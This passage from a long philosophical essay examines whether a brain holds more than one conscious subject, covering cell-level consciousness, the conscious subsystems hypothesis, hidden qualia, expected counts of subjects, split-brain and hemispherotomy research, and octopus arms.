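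Sevush has a similar answer. A neuron's output carries at most several hundred bits a second, too little to describe a rich experience, but the choice of which cells fire can carry much more. If 50 cells out of 100 fire, there are about 10²⁹ possible selections. (Sevush gives about 4 × 10¹², so he understates his own case.)

The Marines analogy explains how cells could jointly produce one answer. But a Marine needs to know only when to raise his banner, not who the president is. Likewise, a neuron could do its job without knowing what the report it helps produce is about, so the report is no evidence that any neuron has the experience described.

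Stone supports the objection with the example of the mathematician Kurt Gödel suddenly grasping how his incompleteness proof should go. Either a network is the subject of this realisation, or one neuron needs enormous computing power. Edwards can reject both options. The abstract of his lecture *Why neither brains nor computers can be conscious, but cells might be* (2006) describes each cell as a separate observer and doesn't claim that cells think. The network would work out the proof, and many cells would experience the result. In his 2023 review, Anthony Trewavas asks why brains grew so large if a single dendritic tree is enough for consciousness. On Edwards's view, the answer is that an observer needs a great many other cells to prepare what it observes.

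But a cell's input need not be what it experiences. A neuron receives a pattern of electrical potentials, and nothing in that pattern is red or looks like a proof. When the gym discusses elephants, player A sees only tokens. Edwards grants that science has no rules yet for deciding how much interpretation is already in the input and how much the cell adds. He could fairly reply that nothing in the firing of a whole brain is red either. Still, a network theorist can explain why the brain's signals concern elephants by pointing to their effects throughout the brain, where they guide memory, speech and movement, while a single cell only fires or stays silent.

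Edwards has a better reply to people who say that they don't feel like a crowd. No cell receives signals about what the others experience, so none would know that the others are conscious. If the signals represent one person in one place, every cell that receives them will take itself to be that person. Stone wonders whether this would make him millions of people. Edwards and Somov prefer to say that a person is a story that a colony of cells tells itself. Stone objects that a story has no weight, while he weighs 160 pounds.

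### What the view implies for the gym

The Churchlands assumed that no neuron in a brain understands English. Edwards can agree that no neuron *works out* what a sentence means. But if understanding requires experience, and only single cells have experiences, then either some neurons understand English or nobody does, so the Churchlands would need to argue for their premise.

On this view, the gym as a whole would have no experience, because nothing in the hall receives all the tokens at once. Strictly, the players wouldn't be subjects either. The experiences in the hall would belong to neurons inside the players' heads, and having the players process Chinese would not add another subject.

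The view also means that nobody's experience has to fade during Chalmers's chain of replacements. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of the woman looking at the apple, one by one, with silicon chips that have no experience. Each time they replace a conscious cell, one subject disappears, while the remaining cells receive the same signals as before and see the apple as vividly as ever. The number of subjects falls from perhaps a million to none.

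Chalmers could repeat his argument inside one cell. If the surgeons replaced a conscious neuron a few molecules at a time, its experience would disappear suddenly, fade, or survive the whole process. Edwards would probably say that the experience disappears when the wave does, though he has not yet found the wave.

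## Whether brains contain further conscious subsystems

Edwards thinks that a brain contains many subjects but isn't one itself. A less radical suggestion is that the person who reports seeing the room is a subject, and some parts of their brain also have experiences, which the person never learns about. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules call this the conscious subsystems hypothesis in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*. They examined it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to divide money between helping people and helping animals. If a human brain contains hundreds of subjects and each can suffer, a person in pain might matter far more than we think.

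They state the argument for the hypothesis like this:

1. Some subsystems of the brain would be conscious in isolation.
2. A subsystem that would be conscious in isolation remains conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
3. So some subsystems of the brain are conscious.

Block's China brain supports the second premise. Its citizens are conscious on their own, and presumably none would lose consciousness by picking up a radio. So anyone who accepts that the nation as a whole feels pain accepts that conscious beings can remain conscious while making up a larger one. This is only one favourable case, but it means the argument depends mostly on the first premise.

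### Broadcasting within a subsystem

Global workspace theory gives one reason to believe the first premise. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. According to Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Emerge from a Data Broadcast*, the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars took the theory's central idea from early AI programs, in which specialised routines shared a store of information called a blackboard. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* gives an example of a specialised process in the brain, the one that turns incoming sound into recognisable speech.

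Michael St. Jules, who later helped write the Rethink Priorities report, argued in 2020 that information can also be broadcast within a subsystem. Suppose that one group of cells in the visual cortex detects a moving edge and signals this to twenty nearby groups, but the signal goes no further. The broadcast is local relative to the whole brain, but it may be global relative to the visual cortex. Unless the whole brain is special in some way, the theory seems to imply that the visual cortex would be conscious of the edge.

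Other theories face the same difficulty. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme identifies experience with recurrent processing, in which signals travel in loops between brain areas or between layers of one area. *The unproductive search for simple solutions to consciousness* (2020) reports that Lamme considered loops within the sensory areas enough. The post argues against this because wider activity also contributes, mainly by connecting what we perceive with how we feel about it. But even if Lamme is right, he was explaining how a *person* comes to see something. A loop in the visual cortex might contribute to that person's experience without giving the visual cortex an experience of its own.

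Two neurons that excite each other form a loop, so it is hard to argue that the visual cortex is the smallest conscious subsystem. *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020) discusses a paper which argues that many theories, taken literally, would apply to networks of about a dozen neurons. The post replies that workspace theory and most of the others were never meant to stand alone, and only explain why *brain-like* systems are conscious. This is a reasonable way to avoid concluding that thermostats are conscious, but it does less to rule out conscious subsystems, because a patch of cortex with 200 million neurons is already very like a brain.

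### Insects, and experiences we can't detect

Carl Shulman, whose argument Fischer and colleagues discuss, compares parts of the human brain with whole insect brains. Some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Nobody knows whether insects are conscious, but some evidence suggests they are. Shulman thinks that a human brain contains many subsystems that are at least as complex as an insect's brain and more capable. So anyone who takes the possibility of insect consciousness seriously should give some weight to the idea that such a subsystem would be conscious by itself.

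In *Hidden Qualia*, Shiller challenges the obvious objection that we would notice any further conscious subsystems in our brains. He argues that we might have hidden qualia, which are felt qualities that contribute to what it is like to be us but have no tendency to affect our beliefs when we introspect. He assumes that having an experience doesn't even partly consist in believing that one has it. If so, someone could have a vivid experience and never notice it.

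He first argues that hidden qualia are possible. During an absorbing lecture, you may hear the air conditioning without forming any belief about the sound. You would notice it if you tried, but other experiences might take more effort to notice, and Shiller thinks it would be arbitrary to limit how hidden qualia can be. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the end of a scale can differ in kind from the rest of it. A lamp stays lit as we dim it, but at the end of the scale it is off. His argument from animals is better. If a chicken feels pain but can't form beliefs about its own mind, then it has a feeling it can't introspect.

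He gives two reasons to think that we actually have hidden qualia. The first is that introspection, like eyesight, probably has limits. We can't see ultraviolet light because seeing it wouldn't have helped our ancestors enough to justify the resources it required. Knowing about every one of their experiences wouldn't have helped them much either, so it would be surprising if introspection missed nothing. This shows that we should expect to miss some experiences if the brain produces them in many places, but it doesn't show that the brain does so.

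His other reason is that there are many places to look. He describes five:

- The cerebellum and other regions outside the cortex might produce experiences.
- Each hemisphere might produce its own copy of the same experience.
- Neurons that fire at random might produce something like radio static.
- Experience might continue in the deepest stages of sleep and leave no memory.
- Some experiences might never change, so that we never notice them.

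Shiller argues that if each of the five kinds has some fair chance of existing, and the chances are independent, then at least one quite likely exists. For example, if each kind had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. But the chances don't seem to be independent, because none of the five kinds can exist unless experience can occur without any link to introspection.

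The cerebellum is the most interesting candidate for a conscious subsystem. It takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume and, according to Shiller, contains about half its neurons. It uses information about balance, muscle tension and limb position to guide movement. Shiller thinks the case for experience in the cerebellum is about as strong as the case for experience in relatively simple vertebrates. Supporters of integrated information theory would disagree, because they regard its circuits as too modular. Counting neurons won't settle this disagreement, which is about what makes any neural tissue conscious.

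Even if Shiller is right about hidden qualia, there might be no further subjects. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller, January 24, 2017* (2017), he distinguishes the idea that the cerebellum is a subject from his own, stronger claim that some hidden qualia belong to *us*. He offers the rough comparison that our eyes don't gather colour at the edges of vision, although we think we see the whole scene in colour. We can be wrong about our own experience without there being another subject who has it. Fischer and colleagues infer further subjects from unavailable experiences by assuming that experiences belong to different subjects if they aren't integrated with or accessible to one another. They note that this assumption is controversial and don't endorse it.

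Shiller also describes a discovery that might rule out hidden qualia, namely that a process involves experience only when attention connects it to the brain's model of itself. If so, nothing beyond the reach of introspection would feel like anything, which would rule out most of the candidates at once.

### Observer windows

In *Hierarchical consciousness*, Riddle and Schooler (2024) proposed the Nested Observer Windows model, in which the brain contains a very large number of possible subjects. An observer window is a system, bounded in space and time, within which the brain combines information. A region of the cortex can be a window, and so can a single neuron inside it. Riddle and Schooler compare the arrangement to a mosaic in which every tile is itself a mosaic. Each window works at its own speed, and larger windows are slower.

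Riddle and Schooler describe how researchers could look for these windows in recordings of electrical activity. Activity in the parts of a single window rises and falls together, without delay. Two windows at the same level also share a rhythm, but one lags slightly behind the other. Between levels, the strength of a faster rhythm in the smaller window varies with the timing of a slow rhythm in the larger one. These links are loose, so the smaller windows keep some independence. For example, a reader whose mind has wandered may keep moving her eyes across the words and even turn the page. The model predicts that the smaller windows handling the words are then not linked in this way to the larger ones.

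Riddle and Schooler leave open whether anything in her brain is still experiencing the words. They place a person's familiar experience in the top window, but they set out three possibilities that fit their model: only the top window is conscious, every window above some threshold is, or all of them are. So the model gives us a list of systems that might satisfy the first premise and ways of finding them, but no particular reason to think that any system below the top does satisfy it.

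Riddle and Schooler do suggest some tests. In one, researchers would ask one personality of a patient with dissociative identity disorder to remember a list of digits while another personality counted backwards. Most people do worse when they try two demanding tasks at once. If this patient didn't, Riddle and Schooler would count it as evidence for parallel streams of consciousness. It would certainly be evidence that the two tasks used separate resources. But people can walk and talk at the same time without doing either much worse, and few would conclude that the walking involves a separate stream of consciousness.

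Another test would measure how the integration of information changes from one level to the next. A sharp change at some level would favour a threshold there, while a steady change would favour consciousness at every level. Riddle and Schooler admit that nobody can yet identify the relevant processes precisely enough for this test. A sharp change would also mark the start of consciousness only if consciousness depends on this kind of integration, and the measurements couldn't show that it does.

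### Theories based on what people report

Fischer and colleagues think the claims behind the hypothesis are very unlikely to be true. They first object to using scientific theories to support the first premise. Researchers usually look for neural correlates of consciousness, conditions in the brain that reliably accompany what people say they experience. Suppose people report seeing a picture when a certain kind of looped signal is present and report nothing when it is absent. We learn something from this about human beings who can report, but we can't conclude that anything with such loops is conscious.

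They illustrate the mistake with electrons. An electron affects other particles, which affect it back, so in a very loose sense it takes part in a loop. But nobody has found a correlation between electrons influencing one another and reports of experience, so research on loops in human brains gives us no reason to think that electrons are conscious. St. Jules came to think that in 2020 he had overextended some of the theories.

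Theorists who *identify* consciousness with a process such as global broadcasting can't use this defence. As *Trivial Realisation Argument* (2015) points out, they must accept that whatever carries out the process is conscious, though they can wait for more evidence about which systems carry it out. Fischer and colleagues recognise that some theories make this bolder claim, but reply that it deserves much less confidence because it goes well beyond the experiments. The first premise therefore either has no support from the science or is at least as uncertain as the controversial theory it depends on.

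This is a good objection to the claim that science has already shown subsystems to be conscious, but it gives us no reason to think that they aren't. Suppose a picture appears so briefly that a volunteer says she saw nothing, although her visual cortex responded to it. Researchers would classify the response as unconscious even if her visual cortex had a vivid experience of the picture, because it has no way to tell them. Closer to Truth's *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* argues that no general theory of consciousness is attainable. If that is right, general theories may never be able to establish whether subsystems are conscious.

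### What a patch of cortex does

The second objection is that functionalism doesn't support the first premise either. For functionalists, a state is conscious because of its causal role, not because of the amount of processing behind it. A fruit fly has roughly 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many. Even if flies are conscious, it doesn't follow that a human brain contains hundreds of thousands of conscious subsystems.

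Evolution shaped a fly's brain to find food, avoid danger and find a mate, whereas it shaped a fly-sized patch of human cortex to make a small contribution to a person's behaviour. Fischer and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that such a patch also does everything a fly's brain does. The human brain's extra neurons have more obvious uses, such as seeing finer detail, distinguishing more categories and sending results to more places. They add that some functions that consciousness may need, such as selective attention, seem to bring many processes together, so one brain is unlikely to perform them thousands of times over.

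This argument works well against Shulman's comparison if the comparison relies on size alone. Ten thousand players in the Chinese gym don't have an insect's mind merely because there are ten thousand of them. But a subsystem doesn't have to copy a fly to be conscious. Functionalists commonly allow that octopuses and humans both feel pain, although the two differ greatly. The first premise requires only that *some* subsystem is organised in one of the many ways that might be enough for consciousness. Fischer and colleagues are right to ask for positive evidence of this, and they know of none. But their argument about flies is stronger against thousands of conscious subsystems than against two or three.

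It also matters what "in isolation" means. If surgeons cut a patch of cortex off from all its inputs and outputs, it would have nothing to perceive or control, and most functionalists would deny that it was conscious. If they gave it artificial inputs and let its outputs move a small robot, there might be a better case that it was conscious. But the robot and the artificial inputs would have given it a role that it doesn't have in the brain, so we could learn little from its consciousness in the laboratory about what it feels in a head.

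Hemispheres avoid most of these difficulties. In a comment on the report, Luke Roelofs calls them an especially promising case, because we don't need a theory to show that one could be conscious by itself. People who have lost a hemisphere can say that they are conscious. A hemisphere also has much of what functionalists require for consciousness, since it receives information from the senses and helps to control the body.

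Strictly, the system that reports is one hemisphere together with the midbrain and other structures below the cortex. If each hemisphere forms a conscious system with the same midbrain, the two systems overlap. Roelofs thinks that allowing overlap makes subjects very difficult to count, since it brings back the nearly identical candidates that integrated information theory uses its exclusion rule to remove. St. Jules replied by suggesting rules for counting. For instance, if two conscious parts make up a conscious whole, we might count any two of the three, but not all three. That would avoid counting the same neurons too often for moral purposes, but it doesn't tell us how many subjects there are.

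### Counting subjects we may not have

Fischer and colleagues don't need to believe in conscious subsystems to calculate how much they might matter. An expected number is an average in which each possible number counts in proportion to its probability. Let N be the number of subjects if the hypothesis is true, and p the probability that it is. If we also assume that there is exactly one subject when the hypothesis is false, then:

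expected subjects = p × N + (1 − p) × 1

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's brain about 220 million. If there were one subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would contain around 400. Suppose we give each premise a probability of only 0.2. Both are then true with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the expected number of subjects is 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

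If the comparison is with insects, the subsystems are smaller. Dividing the brain's 86 billion neurons into groups of 10,000 gives 8.6 million groups. The calculation relies on the two premises and the further claim that the whole brain divides into conscious subsystems of this size. If each of these three claims has a probability of 0.05, given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. The expected number of conscious subsystems is still 1,075. With probabilities of 0.2, it is nearly 69,000.

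| Neurons in each subsystem | Subsystems in a human brain | Probability that they are all conscious | Expected subjects in a human | Expected subjects in the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | about 400 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | about 17 | 1 (chicken) |
| 10,000 | 8.6 million | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 | about 1,076 | 1 (insect) |
| 10,000 | 8.6 million | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | about 68,801 | about 177 (chicken) |

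Someone who accepts the numbers in the second row is still 99.99 per cent sure that a human brain contains only one subject. Almost all of the expected 1,076 subjects come from the remote possibility that it contains millions. To bring the expected number down to 2, we would have to lower each of the three probabilities to about 0.005. The result therefore depends mostly on how many pieces we imagine the brain divided into, and we can increase that number by imagining smaller pieces.

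The first calculation also leaves out a step. Its two premises imply that *some* subsystems are conscious, which would be true if only one were. To get 400, we must also assume that the whole brain divides into parts the size of a chicken's brain and that every one of them is conscious. If we give this claim a probability of 0.2 as well, the expected number falls from 17 to about 4. All three calculations assume that the subsystems don't overlap.

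### Whether to act on the numbers

Fischer and colleagues advise against using these figures to decide how to spend money. One reason is that animals would have conscious subsystems too. In the last row of the table, a human has about 389 times as many expected subjects as a chicken, nearly the same as the ratio of their neurons. The lowest estimate they cite, without endorsing it, is that if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a person's, campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens do about 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the campaigns would still do 500 times as much good, which is more than enough to offset the 389-fold difference in expected subjects.

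Another reason is that theories that imply there are subjects throughout the brain tend to imply that very small animals are subjects as well. An average human body carries 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, and about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. Someone who took the expected numbers of subjects seriously might have to spend far more on studying the welfare of mites and ants, and perhaps give them priority over people.

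Even if the subsystems were conscious, they could add to suffering only if their experiences felt good or bad. Those feelings would also have to correlate with what the person reports, or we couldn't tell whether relieving her headache helped the subsystems or harmed them. The report's calculations assume both conditions hold for the sake of argument.

The paper's most general reason is that the probabilities are fragile as well as low. No current observation would correct them, and someone could invent an opposite theory on which small brains have the most intense feelings because they cannot control them. The paper suggests treating different kinds of brain roughly alike for now, or limiting the share of money that depends on such theories. A strict believer in expected value might object that fragile probabilities should still count. But if equally speculative theories recommend opposite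 policies, the answer will depend on which of them somebody happened to include in the calculation.

Fischer and colleagues say that a technology that let subsystems report their own experiences could change the situation completely. One reader answered that we already have one, a form of psychotherapy in which people observe and talk to different parts of themselves. St. Jules replied that these parts' reports have to pass through the attention and speech of the whole person, so they may show only that the whole person can have different kinds of experience.

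## What divided and disconnected brains show

The hemispheres are the best candidates for conscious parts of a brain, because people who have lost one can still report experiences. In other patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres but left both working, so researchers can test each one almost separately.

### The split-brain operation

The corpus callosum is a band of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading across the brain. Smaller connecting bundles usually remain, and both hemispheres keep their links to the brainstem, the senses and the muscles. The patients behave normally most of the time.

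In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga revealed the effects of the operation by sending information to one hemisphere at a time. Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives signals from the right half, controls the right hand and, in most people, produces speech.

Luke Roelofs describes a typical result on the blog iCog. Researchers flash "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says that she saw only "ring". She picks out a key with her left hand and a ring with her right, but never a keyring. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He said "dog", drew a fire with his left hand and never mentioned a hot dog. The result resembles James's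 row of men, but with two men, since each side has only one word of the compound.

Tononi thought that split-brain patients have two separate streams of experience. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the 2004 paper that introduced his theory, he modelled the operation as splitting one main complex into two smaller ones. He also allowed for a third, much weaker complex made up of both hemispheres and the structures below them that send signals to both. The exclusion postulate, a later addition to the theory, rules out this third complex because it overlaps the other two.

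### Nagel's question

Thomas Nagel asked in 1971 how many minds a split-brain patient has. He considered one, two, and one that occasionally becomes two, and found something wrong with each answer. Two people can work together smoothly, as when they use a two-handed saw, so the patient's normal behaviour doesn't rule out two minds. But if two minds can look like one, Nagel reasoned, perhaps everybody has two that run so closely in parallel that nobody notices.

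He also didn't think the count would end at two minds. Suitable cuts could separate vision from speech within one hemisphere, so each hemisphere might contain several cooperating minds. "Where is one to stop?" he asked. He concluded that our ordinary idea of a person fails in these cases.

One could deny that conclusions about split-brain patients extend to everyone else, because an intact brain exchanges far more information between its halves than a split one does. But this reply requires some account of how much exchange is enough. Roelofs instead accepts the conclusion that Nagel thought absurd. On this view, the hemispheres, their parts and the whole brain are all conscious, and the operation only makes the whole brain less unified. A recent paper, *Hemispheric disparity theory*, also denies that an ordinary person has one mind and calls the mind's unity only apparent.

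The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter has made the fullest case that a split-brain patient contains two subjects without claiming that everybody does. As Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, reconstruct it, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who has lost one hemisphere is conscious.
2. A split-brain patient minus the left hemisphere is just like such a person, and so is the patient minus the right hemisphere.
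3. So each hemisphere, with the rest of the body, is enough to produce experience.
4. Two experiences belong to one subject only if there is something it is like to have them together.
5. There is something it is like to have them together only if the person can use both at once in speech, reasoning and action.
6. Split-brain patients can't do this with what reaches different hemispheres.
7. So there are two subjects.

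The first three steps establish two *sources* of experience, which might still belong to one subject. Schechter accepts this, and allows that two hemispheres in contact might interact so closely that they form a single mind. The fifth step is the most controversial. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers have suggested that the patient might have one unified experience without being able to use all of it at once. The woman in Roelofs's example would then see "key" and "ring" together but be unable to say so. This is coherent, but she would be wrong about something as simple as whether she saw a word.

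### Whether consciousness divides when perception does

The sixth step depends on what the patients can do, and *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (Yair Pinto and colleagues, 2017) challenged it. Pinto's team tested two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. Neither could reliably compare a shape on the left with one on the right, so perception did seem divided. But wherever something appeared in the visual field, both patients could report its presence and location, whether they spoke or used either hand. On the textbook account, they should have needed the left hand to respond to things on the left. The team inferred that one conscious subject was receiving two unconnected streams of visual information. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) defends a similar conclusion, that automatic processes are split while conscious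 ones remain unified.

Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the patients may have been cross-cueing, or passing information from one hemisphere to the other through the body. If something appears on the left, the right hemisphere might cause a slight turn of the head, which the left hemisphere can detect. The patient could then say "left" even though no information had crossed between the hemispheres inside the brain. Cross-cueing could easily convey a simple answer like this, but it would convey a detailed picture poorly.

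Pinto's findings, if they hold up, weaken the evidence that there are two subjects. But even without cross-cueing, they would not establish that there is only one, because two subjects in one body might each have some control over both hands.

Bekir and colleagues looked for the same unity in a new group of patients. Three (NR, TJ and LJ) had lost the whole corpus callosum. The fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. In one test, the patient looked straight ahead and said how many fingers the experimenter held up on one side. In another, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the matching place on the same hand or the other one. The patients also named objects by touch.

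| Correct answers | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers held up on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Fingers held up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Touch, shown on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Touch, shown on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
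| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The three patients with complete cuts did well when a task stayed within one hemisphere and badly when it needed both, as the classic studies would predict. But the numbers are small. NR's three objects out of five count as a failure and BT's four out of five as a success, a difference of one object.

When the experimenter put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there. Yet she could use her left thumb to show where that hand had been touched. When she tried to copy a pattern of coloured blocks with her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. A single subject with poor access to some information might behave this way, but it would be odd for that subject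 to blame her eyes and then see the pattern well enough to copy it.

### A centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues expected BT to combine visual but not tactile information from the two sides, because they thought the splenium mainly carried vision, but he passed every test. According to Fernandez (2025) in *New findings in split-brain science*, BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when an artery became congested. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues studied brain scans from the same group of patients. Activity in the two halves of BT's brain was coordinated much as in a healthy person, while complete cuts caused widespread disruption of this coordination.

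BT also had more time to recover. He took his first tests almost six years after surgery, whereas the others took theirs after 6 to 34 months. Earlier patients with only the splenium left had failed some tests in the first months, so the brain may need years to reroute signals, and it seems to need some remaining fibres to carry them. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) reports simulations in which connections below the cortex could not keep the hemispheres coordinated alone.

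Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suggests that a critical section at the back may be enough for unified conscious experience. But the tests measured whether information crosses between the hemispheres, and Nagel's two minds running in parallel would pass them too. BT can use information from both sides together, so Schechter's argument gives no reason to find two subjects in him. Integrated information theory might still imply that there are two, because the bridge between his hemispheres is so thin. If his whole brain had less integrated information than one hemisphere, then on that theory he would not be a single subject, however well he did on the tests.

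### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons used to treat some children with severe epilepsy by removing the whole diseased hemisphere, an operation called hemispherectomy. They now usually prefer hemispherotomy, which leaves the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact but cuts its connections to the rest of the brain.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, examined 26 people after hemispherotomy, most of them teenagers or adults by then. IQ scores, available for 22 of them, ranged from 47 to 102, with a median of 77. In the person who scored 102, only the left hemisphere was still connected. Twelve people with only the right hemisphere connected had verbal scores, which ranged from 60 to 90. There are no scores from before surgery, so the low ones may reflect the original disease as much as the operation.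 But a person can clearly talk and solve problems with one connected hemisphere, the brainstem and other structures below the cortex.

These patients are less useful for Schechter's second step than they first appear, because most became ill in early childhood, when a right hemisphere can probably still take over language. An adult split-brain patient's right hemisphere usually hasn't taken over language, so it isn't an exact duplicate of one that has. The Wada test is a closer comparison. In it, doctors briefly put one hemisphere of an adult to sleep to find out which side controls language. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) cite studies of this test, along with research on brain injury and hemisphere removal, as evidence that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness.

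### Islands of awareness

Hemispherotomy also leaves living brain tissue that can't report any experiences. The disconnected hemisphere receives no sensory input, except sometimes smell, and can't move any muscles. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) asks whether such tissue might still have experiences. It defines an island of awareness as a conscious state that sensory input doesn't shape and that movement can't express. Its other candidates are cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and brains kept alive outside the skull. Vivid dreams make the idea less strange, since dreamers have experiences while sensing little of their surroundings and barely moving.

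Brain scans at first seemed to favour the idea. Bauer and colleagues studied eight isolated hemispheres with little damage to the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together, although its usual opposition to activity in other parts of the brain was weaker. In the two patients scanned both before and after surgery, a single network had become two that worked independently.

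Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues review evidence that such networks can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and even in coma, so finding one in an isolated hemisphere is weak evidence that the hemisphere is aware. They also review evidence that these networks can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences, which casts doubt on whether consciousness requires them.

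Colombo and colleagues instead analysed scalp-electrode recordings of ten awake children from before surgery and from 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons had isolated an entire hemisphere in seven children and the rear part of one in three. The study measured the strength of slow waves (0.5 to 2 per second) and the spectral exponent, which describes how fast the signal's power falls as frequency rises. If power at frequency *f* is roughly proportional to *f*^β, the exponent is β. When β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and when β is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent means slow activity dominates, as it does in deep sleep.

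After surgery, all ten children had stronger slow waves and a more negative exponent in the isolated cortex. The team compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children, awake and napping. Those from the isolated cortex fell between the values for the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while those from the other hemisphere stayed close to the values for wakefulness. A large part of the children's cortex showed activity resembling deep sleep while they were awake, in some cases years after the operation.

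Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. In the studies they cite, people woken from non-REM sleep reported dreams 12 to 45 per cent of the time, so slow waves don't guarantee unconsciousness. The isolated tissue was also diseased, and its activity resembled light sleep even before surgery. After surgery, its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of natural sleep.

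The recordings are weaker evidence about hemispheres in general. Each child's hemispheres lost their connections to each other, but only the one that also lost its connections to the structures below showed marked slowing. The likely cause is the loss of signals from below, including those that keep the cortex awake. Both hemispheres still receive those signals in split-brain patients and in everybody else, so a hemisphere could be unconscious when isolated and still have experiences of its own in a working brain.

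### Parts with no way to report

A split-brain patient's right hemisphere can guide the left hand, but a drawing made this way is weaker evidence of experience than it seems. Gottlieb and Fischer cite a patient who had lost awareness of one side of what was in front of her. When shown two pictures of a house, one with flames on the side she didn't consciously see, she kept choosing the one without flames. Unconscious vision can evidently guide a sensible choice, so it might guide a drawing too.

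According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, split-brain patients don't report a second personality, even when one hand reaches for clothes they don't want to wear. This doesn't rule out a second conscious subject, because the patients' speech comes from one hemisphere. If a second subject depended on the other hemisphere, the speaker might not know about it.

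An isolated hemisphere can't respond by moving a hand, so researchers must rely on measures such as the spectral exponent. Like other correlates of consciousness, these measures were established in whole people, partly from their reports, and an isolated hemisphere can't give a report to confirm that the measures apply to it. Bauer and colleagues and Colombo and colleagues all recommend magnetic stimulation as a next step, to test how complex the tissue's response is, but using that method would also mean assuming that a measure established in whole people applies to an isolated hemisphere.

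It is even harder to test whether a patch of visual cortex in a healthy brain is conscious, because the patch cannot report or act on its own, and giving it a way to do so would change its role. Evidence of consciousness in a separated part would not show whether separation had created a conscious subject or revealed one that was already there.

### Estimates for split brains and octopuses

In work for Rethink Priorities, Joe Gottlieb gives at most a 0.1 chance that a split-brain patient contains more than one subject. An octopus has about 350 million of its 500 million neurons in its arms, and Gottlieb considers whether its brain and each arm might be separate subjects with pleasant or unpleasant experiences. He gives a 0.025 chance that an octopus normally contains up to nine such subjects, and a 0.035 chance that it does so only in rare circumstances, such as after its arms are amputated.

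Gottlieb assumes one subject per animal unless there is strong evidence for more. He also thinks unconscious processes can produce sophisticated behaviour. A severed octopus arm grasps things and pulls away from a pin, but the legs of people with complete spinal injuries also pull back from things those people can't feel. When a researcher injected acid into octopuses' arms, the animals groomed the spot until a local anaesthetic took effect. Since the central brain seems to process these signals, the octopus may feel pain *in* the arm without the arm feeling anything.

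Gottlieb and Fischer point out that Schechter's argument can't be applied to octopus arms, because we know of no conscious creature that is just like an octopus arm. An octopus can also use its eyes to steer one arm through a maze, so its arms are less independent of the brain than experiments on severed arms suggest.

The octopus estimates are therefore easier to defend than the one for split brains. We have no good evidence that an arm is conscious even by itself, whereas one hemisphere can support a conscious person. Gottlieb keeps the split-brain figure low partly because on some plausible accounts, such as Bayne and Chalmers's, there is only one subject. But the figure also depends on his starting assumption, and the number of subjects in a split-brain patient is the point in dispute. Someone who accepted Schechter's fifth step would probably put the figure well above 0.1.

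We can use these figures to calculate the expected number of subjects, as before. If a split-brain patient has a 0.1 chance of being two subjects and is otherwise one, the expected number is 1.1. If an octopus has a 0.025 chance of being nine subjects and is otherwise one, the expected number is 1.2. The octopus hypothesis therefore adds more expected subjects, even though it is less probable.

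## Whether joining a larger mind can end a part's consciousness

A person with only one working hemisphere can be conscious, but it is unclear whether a hemisphere has experiences of its own when it is joined to another. If it does, an ordinary brain contains more than one subject. If it doesn't, merely being joined to another hemisphere prevents it from having the separate consciousness it would have alone.

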